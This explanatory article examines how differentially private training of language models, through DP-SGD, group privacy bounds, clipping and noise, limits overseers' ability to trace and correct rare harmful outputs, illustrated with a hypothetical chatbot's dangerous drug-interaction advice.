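# How privacy guarantees in training affect the detection and correction of rare harmful behaviour in AI models

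## What does a privacy guarantee in training promise, and what do overseers need?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one unit of data, such as one person's record, only slightly changes the probability of any result of a computation. Researchers first devised it for databases, so that a hospital could publish its patients' average length of stay without revealing whether any one patient was in the records. In machine learning, the result is a trained model. Large language models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word, including personal details. So Google's VaultGemma Team (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained a language model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) under DP from the start.

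The people who oversee an AI model, including the developer's safety staff, outside auditors and regulators, often care about a few records, such as a poisoned document, a report of an accident, or the few examples that concern a small group of users. Training that limits how much any single record can affect the model may also limit the effect of these records.

Suppose a company's chatbot answers everyday health questions well, with one rare exception. When a user who takes an uncommon heart medicine asks for a cold remedy, the chatbot recommends one that is dangerous to combine with that medicine. Three users report the advice. The company, which has promised its users privacy, wants to know where the advice came from, how many other people have received it and how to stop it.

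### The definition

Let D be a training dataset, and let D′ be a neighbouring dataset, meaning D with one record added or removed. Let A be a training procedure that involves chance, so that A(D) is the model it produces from D, and let S be any set of possible models. In the form that Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

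P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how much a probability can fall as well as rise. The probabilities come from the random choices made during training.

S can be the set of models with any given property, including a behaviour. Suppose S is all the models that give the dangerous advice about the cold remedy, and training without one particular forum post would produce such a model with a probability of 0.1 percent. At ε = 2, exp(ε) is about 7.4, so training with the post produces such a model with a probability of at most about 0.74 percent, plus a tiny δ. The same limit applies to useful records. If S is instead all the models that give safe advice, and the chance of getting one is 1 percent without a particular corrective example, adding that example can raise the chance to at most about 7.4 percent, plus δ.

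Smaller values of ε (epsilon) mean stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the model would not depend on the data and would be useless. Ponomareva and colleagues put the usual choice below 1 for simple statistics and at up to 10 for deep learning. At ε = 10, the bound in the forum-post example would exceed 100 percent and rule nothing out, since exp(10) is about 22,000. Ponomareva and colleagues argue that even a weak finite guarantee has practical advantages. The term δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the main bound fails. In the worst case each record could be exposed with probability δ, so developers should set δ far below one divided by the number of records. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, that worst case would expose one record on average.

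An ε also means little unless the reader knows the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record. The unit may be a single training example or everything that one user contributed. In *VaultGemma* it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). A long document can spread over several units, several short documents can share one, and a document repeated in the training mixture counts again each time. DP implies only a weaker guarantee, called group privacy, for several units together. The strength of the guarantee also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. The same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee if the definition lets one record be replaced instead of added or removed. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. The agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential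 Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on judging such claims.

Two further properties, post-processing and composition, determine what overseers may do with a private model. Post-processing means that anything computed from the private model alone keeps the guarantee, with the same ε and δ. Testers can question the chatbot a million times, examine its internal workings or publish it without weakening anyone's privacy. But if an analyst goes back to the training records to score how much each one contributed to the bad advice, that is a new computation on private data, and the model's guarantee does not cover the scores. If the analyst makes the scores private too, composition applies. Privacy losses accumulate over repeated uses of the same data, and in the simplest bound the ε values add up, as do the δ values.

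### One step of private training

For each example used to train a neural network, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error on that example changes as each parameter changes. Ordinary training averages the gradients over a batch of examples, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average error, and repeats.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), now the standard algorithm for private training. It limits each example's influence during training. Abadi and colleagues decided against adding noise to the finished parameters instead, because there is generally no useful, tight account of how those parameters depend on the data, and enough noise to cover the worst case would destroy the model's usefulness.

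1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training examples enters it independently with probability L/N, where L is the expected batch size.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient, replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). Here ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length and C is a fixed cap. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is, while one of length 8 keeps its direction and shrinks to length 1.
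4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by L.
5. Update the parameters by moving them against this noisy average, scaled by a learning rate.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, which researchers call the privacy accountant.

After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the gradient sum by at most C. The noise is scaled to C, so it obscures that change. Random sampling also helps, because any given example is missing from most batches. The noise hinders learning from rare examples more than from common ones, because a rare example has few similar examples to strengthen its gradient relative to the noise.

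The stated ε depends on the accountant as well as the training. Abadi and colleagues calculated ε for a run of 10,000 steps with batches of 1 percent of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their new accounting method gave ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same run because its bound was looser. A stated ε is an upper bound on the privacy loss, so the true loss may be lower.

VaultGemma shows the scale needed to train a language model with a privacy guarantee. Its training took 100,000 steps, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a σ of about 0.61, for a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The huge batch greatly reduces the noise in each update, because step 4 divides the noise by the expected batch size, L.

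As Ponomareva and colleagues point out, the guarantee in the usual analysis covers the whole series of noisy gradients, and therefore every intermediate version of the model as well as the last. An overseer could study all of those versions to find when the cold-remedy advice first appeared, without any loss of privacy. The guarantee does not cover a log of the separate gradients from step 2, because those are raw private data.

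### What the model reveals and who may read the data

None of the six steps hides the data from the developer, whose computers need every example in readable form. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* explains that DP gives no protection if someone hacks the server that holds the data, since it covers only the output of the computation. The usual arrangement, central DP, assumes that a trustworthy party holds all the data. VaultGemma's developers could filter unsafe text and certain personal information out of their training data before the private training began, as they had for an ordinary model.

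*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy lets someone process data without seeing it, while output privacy limits what the recipient of a result can infer about the data behind it. When someone sends a letter, the envelope gives input privacy because it keeps the postal service from reading the contents, and leaving sensitive matters out of the letter gives output privacy. DP-SGD gives output privacy, but input privacy requires other tools.

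Federated learning is one of them. In its original form, the raw data stay on users' phones, which compute updates to a shared model and send only those. An update can still reveal private information. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, observe that a common kind of language model has parameters for each word that change only if the user typed that word. Anyone who sees the update can therefore tell which words the user recently typed. Their remedy, secure aggregation, has each pair of users agree on a random mask, which one user adds to their update and the other subtracts from theirs. Each masked update looks like random numbers, but the masks cancel when the updates are added together. The server learns that at least one user typed a word, but not which users did. The total is still exact, however, so secure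 aggregation alone does not stop one user's unusual phrase from affecting the model.

Google has since combined both kinds of protection. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data to servers with sealed hardware, which the operator cannot look inside. Only programs listed in a public log before the upload receive the decryption keys, and the keys expire, after 30 days in one example. The model is then trained with DP inside the sealed hardware. Google uses the system for its Android keyboard, with models of up to 10 million parameters so far, about a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Whatever the value of ε, an investigator who thinks of a question only after an incident cannot use data already uploaded to answer it, unless one of the listed programs happens to allow it.

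| Arrangement | Can the developer read single records? | Does it limit what the model reveals about one record? |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on a central dataset | Yes | Yes |
| Federated learning alone | No, but single updates may be visible | No |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | No, only totals | No |
| Sealed hardware with DP | No | Yes |
| Deletion of raw data after a deadline | Until the deadline | No |

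Many claims about privacy and oversight confuse the two columns. DP does not stop a safety team from reading the three reported conversations. The team can read them all if the dataset is held centrally, and where it cannot, the obstacle is an access or deletion rule. But DP can still hinder oversight when the developer keeps the raw data. The team may read the three reports, add them to the private training set, and find that the model has hardly changed.

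### Two senses of "rare"

The heart-medicine failure is rare in the sense that few conversations trigger it. *Rare* can also mean that few training examples are relevant to a behaviour.

Tests can easily miss behaviour that is rare in use. Suppose one question in 100,000 leads to the dangerous advice. A test of 1,000 typical questions has about a 1 percent chance of finding it, yet a chatbot that answers a million questions a day will give the advice about ten times daily. Three reports may therefore mean that the chatbot gave the advice far more than three times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses this problem by measuring how likely each test question is to elicit a behaviour. It then uses the riskiest questions in a small test to estimate how risky the worst questions in a large deployment will be, for instance going from 1,000 questions to 100,000. The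 forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test questions.

The effect of DP depends on how rare something is in the training data. The inequality is defined over training records and has no term for how often users ask about something. Researchers use "the long tail" for the many kinds of example that each appear only a few times. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that models trained with DP-SGD make markedly more errors on such data than overall.

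A behaviour can be rare in use but common in the training data, or the reverse. Thousands of web pages may repeat a medical myth about a condition that almost nobody asks about, and a model trained with DP can still learn the myth because learning it doesn't depend on any single page. A single faulty page may also be the only source on a new product that many users ask about. In the heart-medicine case, the reports don't show which training data led to the advice. The chatbot may have learned it from one bad forum post, or from thousands of sound pages that recommend the remedy to the general public, while almost no pages mention the heart medicine. In the second case, no record is at fault, and DP could make matters worse by weakening the influence of the few warnings there are.

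### What overseers need

Overseers faced with such a failure have four tasks, and each leans on the data in its own way.

Auditing data means searching the training records for false, harmful or planted content, ideally before training. Here the company would look for texts that mention the heart medicine and check what they recommend. This requires either access to the records or a way to check records that nobody may read, so input privacy is the main constraint.

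Tracing behaviour to its sources means starting with the bad advice and working back to the records that produced it. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) write in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that people want such methods to find mislabelled or harmful examples, audit a model's failures and assign responsibility in high-stakes decisions. The most direct method is to remove one record, retrain the model and measure the difference. DP requires this difference to be small, so Fu and colleagues see a fundamental tension between DP and these methods. Both kinds of privacy matter for this task, because the company needs the records and needs their effect on the model to be measurable.

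Learning from incidents means working out from the three reports what went wrong and how widespread the problem is. Someone has to notice that the complaints describe the same failure and that all of them involve the heart medicine. A company that can read the conversations may notice this in minutes, but one that sees only noisy totals over many users may never notice it, because three conversations barely change a large total.

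Correcting the failure means changing the chatbot so that it warns these users, without making its other answers worse. If the company puts the three reports into its private training data, the guarantee, by design, limits their effect on the new model. The strictness of that limit depends on the privacy unit, ε and how many records teach the same lesson.

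## How many examples can change a privately trained model's behaviour?

The definition of DP limits the effect of one record, but a company fixing its chatbot will rarely use only one. It has three reports of the dangerous cold-remedy advice, and its staff could write more examples of the right answer. Group privacy limits the combined effect of k such records, which also gives a minimum number of records needed for a change of any given size.

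### From one record to k records

Suppose first that δ = 0, which researchers call pure DP. Let D₀ be the training data without the reports, D₁ the same data with one report added, and so on up to Dₖ. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the definition applies at every step, and each step multiplies the probability of any set of models S by at most exp(ε). After k steps,

P[A(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ exp(kε) · P[A(D₀) ∈ S].

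By the same chain in the other direction, the probability cannot fall below exp(−kε) times its old value. Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, count a replacement as two changes, so rewriting a misleading forum post counts as two changes and deleting it counts as one.

Now let p be the probability of a behaviour before the change and q its probability afterwards. The two limits together require

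k ≥ |ln(q/p)| / ε.

Each record can therefore change the natural logarithm of the probability by at most ε. The table gives the resulting minimum number of records, rounded up.

| Change in the probability of a harmful answer | ε = 0.1 | ε = 2 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 90 percent to 10 percent | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 70 | 4 | 1 |

The first change is a factor of 9 and the second a factor of 1,000, and their natural logarithms are about 2.2 and 6.9. The second change makes a rare failure much rarer, but at a small ε it takes about three times as many records as the first and prevents far fewer bad answers. The same minimums apply to increases. Bounds on data poisoning also take this form, and Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) call one of them loose in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*

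For the 90 percent case at ε = 0.1, the formula's minimum of 22 records is too low. If the harmful answer falls from 90 to 10 percent, the safe answer must rise from 10 to 90 percent, and the same factor limits that rise. The first record can raise the safe answer only from 10 percent to about 11. Applying both limits at every step raises the minimum to 33 records, and *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that a bound built this way cannot be improved in general. The other entries in the table do not change. With the company's three reports, a 90 percent failure rate could fall at best to 86.5 percent if ε = 0.1, and to about 0.5 percent if ε = 2.

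The probabilities p and q average over the random choices made during training and the random choice of words when the finished model answers. Drawing an answer to a fixed question is post-processing, so the inequality covers answers as well as models. An average of 10 percent may mean that every training run yields a model that errs one time in ten, or that one run in ten yields a model that always errs. The company has only one model, from one run. If it adds two reports, retrains and sees the failure disappear, part of the change may be due to chance in the second run, which the bound does not limit.

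### The effect of δ

When δ is above zero, every step of the chain adds a further δ, and the later steps multiply what the earlier ones added. Two steps give exp(2ε) · P + δ(1 + exp(ε)), where P is the starting probability. After k steps the additions form a geometric series, and Steinke and Steinke's lemma gives its sum:

P[A(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ exp(kε) · P[A(D₀) ∈ S] + δ · (exp(kε) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1).

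The last term grows quickly. With VaultGemma's values, ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, it is about 0.46 for 12 records and 3.4 for 13. No probability exceeds 1, so the inequality sets no limit for 13 or more records. It allows 13 records to turn a behaviour that never occurs into one that always does. Under pure DP, a probability of zero stays at zero however many records change.

δ also matters, even for a few records, when the behaviour is itself very rare. Write c for δ / (exp(ε) − 1). For a fall from p to q, the inequality then rearranges to

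k ≥ (1/ε) · ln[(p + c) / (q + c)].

When p and q are both far above c, this formula gives almost the same result as the earlier one. When q is far below c, reducing it further hardly changes the result. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, c is about 1 in 10,500, and the minimum number of records needed to cut a harmful answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 drops from 70 to 25. If the harmful answer starts at 1 in 100,000, which equals δ, a single record could remove it entirely without violating the guarantee, and a single record could also create a harmful answer at that rate.

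The generic inequality for k records is often much weaker than necessary because it uses a single pair of ε and δ. A mechanism that adds random noise satisfies many such pairs at once, with a smaller δ for every larger ε. For a statistic released once with Gaussian noise, *Gaussian Differential Privacy* summarises all these pairs with one number, μ, and the guarantee for k records is kμ. The pair ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a μ of about 0.33. For such a release, reducing an outcome's probability from 90 to 10 percent takes at least 8 records, compared with a minimum of 2 under the generic inequality. Thirteen records could raise a one-in-a-million probability to about one in three, whereas the generic inequality would allow certainty.

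Ganesh (2024) makes a comparable calculation for DP-SGD in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*. His example is a run of 2,000 steps in which each record has a 1 percent chance of entering a batch, with σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. A standard software library that used the generic conversion reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. The conversion needs a single-record guarantee at a δ far smaller than the group's 10⁻⁶, and the library's arithmetic failed at such small values. Ganesh's method avoids the conversion and shows that ε grows almost in proportion to the group size k, even where ε is already around 50. An infinite ε for a group may therefore come from the accounting rather than the training, although an ε of 50 is also a very weak guarantee.

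### What counts as one record

All of these counts are in privacy units. Suppose ε = 2 and one user of the chatbot files fifty reports about the cold remedy. Under a guarantee for single records, the reports count as fifty units, and the limit of exp(100) is too large to restrict the model's behaviour. Under a guarantee for users, they count as one unit and can change a probability by a factor of at most 7.4, plus δ. To cut the harmful answer from 90 to 10 percent, the company needs reports from at least two users, no matter how many the first one files.

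The difference is large in real data. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used emails from the Enron Corporation, with each sender as one unit. Senders had a median of 2 training records and a mean of 13.2, but one had 5,049. A guarantee for single records protects that sender far less than the others.

Chua and colleagues tested two ways to protect whole users. One is a version of DP-SGD that samples a batch of users, takes several records from each, averages each user's gradients, then clips that average and adds noise. Fifty near-identical reports from one user average out to roughly the gradient of a single report. One report from someone who also sent a thousand ordinary messages has even less influence, because sampling usually misses it and averaging dilutes it when it is included.

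The other way is to keep at most k records per user and add enough noise for a group of k. A cap of ten excludes forty of the fifty reports. Chua and colleagues compared keeping random records, the longest, the shortest, and those most or least predictable to the original model. On the Enron emails, the model predicted text best when trained on the longest records. None of these five rules gives priority to incident reports, but a company could write one that does, as long as it selects each user's records without using anyone else's.

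An email may reveal something about its recipient as well as its sender, so Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, define a privacy guarantee that covers the text of every email a person sent or received. They train on a subset of emails chosen so that nobody is involved in more than a fixed number of them. Each email counts towards the limit of everyone it involves, so their selection method favours emails that involve fewer people. If a company chose its training data this way, an incident report that named a patient, a doctor and a pharmacist would be more likely to be left out than a complaint that named fewer people.

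Units smaller than a person have the opposite effect. *VaultGemma*'s guarantee counts each copy of a document separately, and the same document could appear up to seven times in its data mixture, although for most sources it was fewer than three. If a short safety warning appeared seven times, each time within one sequence, the guarantee for all seven copies together would have an ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The copies could therefore multiply a probability by up to 1.2 million, which gives the model much more room to learn the warning but leaves a private letter copied seven times with much less protection. Where random sampling decides the number of copies, the method in *The Cost of Privacy* (2019) is to apply the group bound up to a chosen number and then add the probability of drawing more. Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* describes the sequence as a natural unit for its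 mixture of sources, but recommends user-level privacy where data clearly belong to particular users.

### How far practice lies above the minimum

The proof of group privacy shows that a given change requires at least a minimum number of records, but not that this minimum is enough for DP-SGD or any other useful training method. At ε = 2, the minimums are so low that they would hardly be an obstacle for a company with three reports. If dozens of examples make no difference, the cause is therefore the training algorithm rather than the definition of privacy.

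The definition permits one sequence to change a model's behaviour much more than Google's announcement suggests. Google says that if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but that the model can generally supply information that many sequences contain. The guarantee alone supports the first claim only for facts that the model would have almost no chance of guessing without that sequence. One sequence could raise the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to about seven in a million, which is still negligible, but it could also raise it from 10 percent to 74 percent.

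In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how often a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, the model recalled even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of them, even at 60 appearances per pass. The pure-DP formula would allow the probability of a correct answer to rise from one in a million to 90 percent with 2 records at ε = 13, or with 3 at ε = 6. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, and its result may not carry over to a run with VaultGemma's very large batches. Still, the definition can't explain why 60 records per pass were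 too few when the formula would allow the change with 3.

In a larger experiment with similar results, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026), researchers planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four language models, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. They gave the models the text that came before each value and checked whether the value appeared in the output. In ordinary training, two of the models reproduced at least half of the values that appeared 10 times, and a third model did so for values that appeared 50 times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, none of the four reproduced any value, even after 50 repetitions. The formula with δ guarantees only that it takes at least 4 copies for a value to go from never appearing to appearing half the time.

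The 50 copies may still have had an effect, because a value can become much more likely and still not appear in a limited number of attempts. But the ordinary runs, which used the same learning rate and number of passes, show that the models could have learned these values. Noor and colleagues also ran the training with clipping but no noise. One model then needed 50 repetitions instead of 10 to reproduce half of the values, and another needed 20 instead of 10. The number of reproduced values fell to zero in all four models only when they added the noise as well.

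## Why do clipping and noise weaken learning from rare examples?

DP-SGD can learn much less from a few records than the definition of DP allows, because it clips gradients and adds noise to them. Clipping removes an advantage that rare examples have in ordinary training, and the noise can obscure what remains of their effect.

### What clipping takes away

An example's gradient is long when the model is badly wrong about the example. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (Tran, Dinh and Fioretto, 2021) gives the gradient for a simple classifier as the prediction error multiplied by the input, so its length grows with both.

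Early in training, the model is wrong about almost everything, so most gradients are large. Its errors on common examples soon shrink because every batch contains many similar examples whose gradients point the same way. An unusual example appears in few batches, and few other examples have gradients similar to its own. The model therefore tends to fit it late, and the example's gradient is still large when most others have become small.

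In ordinary training, a rare example's longer gradient partly makes up for its rarity. One example with a gradient of length 8 moves the parameters as far as eight examples whose gradients have length 1 and point in the same direction. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 removes seven-eighths of the rare example's effect and leaves the common examples unchanged.

Private training can fail to learn correct but uncommon examples, as well as errors and oddities. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) looked for a way to rank images. They rejected gradient length because it varied a lot from one trained model to another, and how early a model learned each image because that depended on the network's design. A measure based on privacy worked better. They trained models with DP-SGD at increasingly strict settings and recorded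 the smallest ε at which the models still classified each image reliably. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they searched for images that scored badly on this measure but well on measures that did not involve privacy. The search found every "1" with serifs in the training data, which is a correct but uncommon way to write the digit.

### How a few examples compare with the noise

Suppose k training examples all push the parameters in the same direction, and clipping has cut each of their gradients to length C. Each example enters a batch with probability q (L/N in the earlier notation). On average, the k examples add kqC to the gradient sum in their shared direction at each step, and kqCT over T steps.

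The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σC at each step. It points backwards as often as forwards, so much of it cancels, and the standard deviation of its total after T steps is only σC√T. Dividing the push by the noise gives

kqCT / (σC√T) = kq√T / σ.

The cap C does not affect the ratio of push to noise, since a higher cap admits longer gradients but requires proportionally more noise. With q = 0.01, T = 1,000 and σ = 1, one example enters about ten batches and contributes a total push of 10C, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 32C. The last column of the table shows how often the noise would outweigh the push and leave the parameters further from what the example teaches than they were at the start.

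| Similar examples (k) | Push relative to noise | Chance of a net move the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 38 percent |
| 3 | 0.95 | 17 percent |
| 10 | 3.2 | Less than 0.1 percent |

Training for longer or sampling each example more often doesn't raise the ratio at a fixed privacy guarantee, because both require more noise. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper on long-tailed data uses a standard result in which the σ needed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to q√T · √ln(1/δ) / ε. Substituting this into the formula cancels q and T, so the ratio becomes proportional to kε / √ln(1/δ). At a fixed ε and δ, only a larger number of similar examples, k, raises it. This scaling is approximate and breaks down when σ is small. Privacy requires a low ratio for k = 1, because if one example's effect on the updates were much larger than the noise, anyone who saw the updates could tell that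 the example was in the data.

Some of the calculation's assumptions overstate the rare examples' influence. It treats their gradients as pointing in one fixed direction and staying at the cap throughout training, but real gradients only partly agree and shrink as the model learns. The calculation also ignores all other examples. In the heart-medicine case, thousands of pages that recommend the cold remedy to the general public may push against the three reports. Warnings about similar drug combinations may push partly in the same direction as the reports, which would raise the effective k.

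The ratio also describes only one direction, whereas DP-SGD adds noise in every direction. In a model with a million parameters, the noise added in one step has a total length of about 1,000σC. When the resulting drift makes the model worse on common examples, their gradients grow and correct some of it. Drift that affects only a rare case is corrected much less. A ratio of 3.2 therefore doesn't guarantee that the model learns anything from ten examples, which may partly explain why 50 or 60 repetitions failed in the experiments by Noor, Ramesh and their colleagues.

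### Why accuracy depends on examples seen once

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model trained on long-tailed data loses significant accuracy if it ignores single examples. He treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle, and assumes that a learner cannot classify a subpopulation well before it has seen a member. In a long-tailed dataset of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of them are so rare that they will hardly ever recur. Others have a true frequency of around 1/n, and together these account for a substantial share of future cases. Because a single example isn't enough to determine which kind of subpopulation it came from, a learner has to memorize examples of both kinds to do well on the more frequent ones.

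Feldman defines the memorization of example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as

mem(i) = P[the model trained on all the data predicts yᵢ for xᵢ] − P[the model trained without example i predicts yᵢ for xᵢ].

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it was in the training data. He then proves that

error ≥ best possible error + τ · (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong),

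where τ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law (the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). In this case τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten classes, a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15 percent.

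DP limits memorization directly. If the most likely label for an example has probability p given the rest of the data, a private learner that sees the example once labels it correctly with an average probability of at most exp(ε) · p + δ. With ten equally likely labels, this limit is about 27 percent at ε = 1 and 74 percent at ε = 2. Above ε ≈ 2.3 it exceeds 100 percent and no longer constrains accuracy. Feldman's theorem therefore explains an unavoidable loss under strict guarantees, but not the losses at an ε of 5 or 8, which are caused by the training algorithm.

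Groups with fewer training examples or more subpopulations also lose more accuracy. Feldman considers two groups that each contain 5,000 subpopulations, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Limiting memorization to 0.5, which corresponds to ε ≈ 1.8 with ten classes, adds about 1.5 percentage points of error in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller. In a group with 50,000 examples but 25,000 subpopulations, it adds about 3.1 points.

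These figures depend on the assumption that labels are hard to predict from other subpopulations. A model that has learned how a whole class of heart medicines interacts with cold remedies might give the right warning for a medicine it has rarely seen, without memorizing anything about it. According to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such proofs apply to typical datasets. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

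Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers trained without privacy. To estimate memorization, they trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70 percent of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each image, they could then compare the models trained on it with those trained without it. Measuring memorization directly would mean retraining many times without each example, which takes millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 images.

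About 32 percent of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, partly because the memorized images included mislabelled ones as well as unusual ones.

In a second test, more relevant to rare cases, Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which a memorized training image raised the accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9 percent of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect this large. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. So in a small share of cases, a correct answer depends heavily on one training example, and DP restricts this kind of dependence. Memorization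 mattered much less in MNIST, where images vary less and each class has many examples.

### When an accurate private model must fail small groups

Feldman's bound concerns average error. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, study how error differs between large and small subpopulations. Their data contain a few large subpopulations and many tiny ones, whose number grows in proportion to dataset size. They measure unfairness as the error on the tiny subpopulations minus the overall error.

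Their first theorem concerns learners with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that make no mistakes on any subpopulation seen more than once. On some data distributions, such learners have an overall error below 2.5 percent but an error at least 50 percentage points higher on the tiny subpopulations, a gap that an overseer would miss by checking only average accuracy.

A second theorem relaxes the accuracy condition, requiring a low error rate only on subpopulations that appear more than about ln 2 / ε times, provided δ is small enough. Privacy makes the learner mislabel rarer subpopulations, with a probability of more than one in six when there are two equally likely labels. The threshold is about seven appearances at ε = 0.1 but below one at ε = 2, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a model like VaultGemma. Sanyal and colleagues, like Feldman, assume that subpopulations lack shared structure.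 In this theorem, knowing the labels of some subpopulations doesn't help the learner label any other.

The conflict depends on the model being accurate overall. Sanyal and colleagues also prove that the gap can shrink under extremely strict privacy, because the learner starts to fail the large subpopulations as well. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the model did badly on everything at very small ε, and the gap was small. Among models with at least 75 percent overall accuracy, the gap was wider when privacy was stricter.

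A simple algorithm from their paper shows why the number of examples matters. It flips each binary label at random with a fixed probability, then gives each subpopulation the majority label among its examples. To guarantee privacy at ε = 0.1, it must flip 47.5 percent of the labels. A subpopulation with five examples then gets the wrong label about 45 percent of the time, one with 100 examples about 31 percent, and one with 1,000 about 6 percent. Better private algorithms need fewer examples, but they must also average over enough examples to hide each one.

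### Clipping and noise in a small neural network

The theorems of Feldman and of Sanyal and colleagues apply to any private learner, so they do not separate the effects of clipping and noise. Zhang and colleagues analyse DP-SGD itself, on a two-layer neural network. Each input in their model contains a feature that all members of its class share, such as the outline of a typical aeroplane. It also contains a random pattern that differs between examples but has some statistical structure specific to the class. The network can classify an input by learning the shared feature, or by memorising the random patterns in training examples and recognising similar ones.

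In the paper's theorem on memorization, clipping multiplies the rate at which the network memorizes patterns by the cap C divided by the combined strength of the class's shared feature and its patterns. The same cap therefore slows memorization more, relative to ordinary training, for a class with stronger inputs. Noise then subtracts from what the network has memorized. A further theorem bounds the training loss by a part that vanishes with more training and a part due to privacy that does not.

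Zhang and colleagues define long-tailed test data as inputs whose patterns align strongly with the weights of a network trained without privacy, which are the cases where memorization helps most. The bound on test error for these inputs contains a noise term that grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. The corresponding term for the data as a whole does not grow this way, probably because a shared feature is disturbed only by noise along its single direction, while the patterns spread over many directions. If the two bounds are equal without privacy, the bound for long-tailed data rises faster once training adds noise. In ordinary training, patterns that are more atypical can reduce the error because they are more distinctive, but with enough noise they no longer improve the bound.

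The theorem compares upper bounds on error, and a higher upper bound does not prove a higher error, so the evidence for higher error comes from the experiments. On artificial data, the ordinary network learned shared features and individual patterns to a similar degree, while DP-SGD suppressed the patterns far more than the features. Private models still came close to the best possible accuracy when the shared feature was strong, but did badly when it was weak.

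Zhang and colleagues then trained larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Real images don't come with separate features and patterns, so the researchers instead scored each test image by how much it added to the statistical variation within its class, and treated the highest-scoring images as the long tail. Accuracy was nearly the same for high- and low-scoring images without privacy, but clearly lower for the high-scoring images with DP-SGD. A guarantee of ε = 8 is too weak for the theorems of Feldman or Sanyal and colleagues to imply such a gap, so this result suggests that DP-SGD itself caused it.

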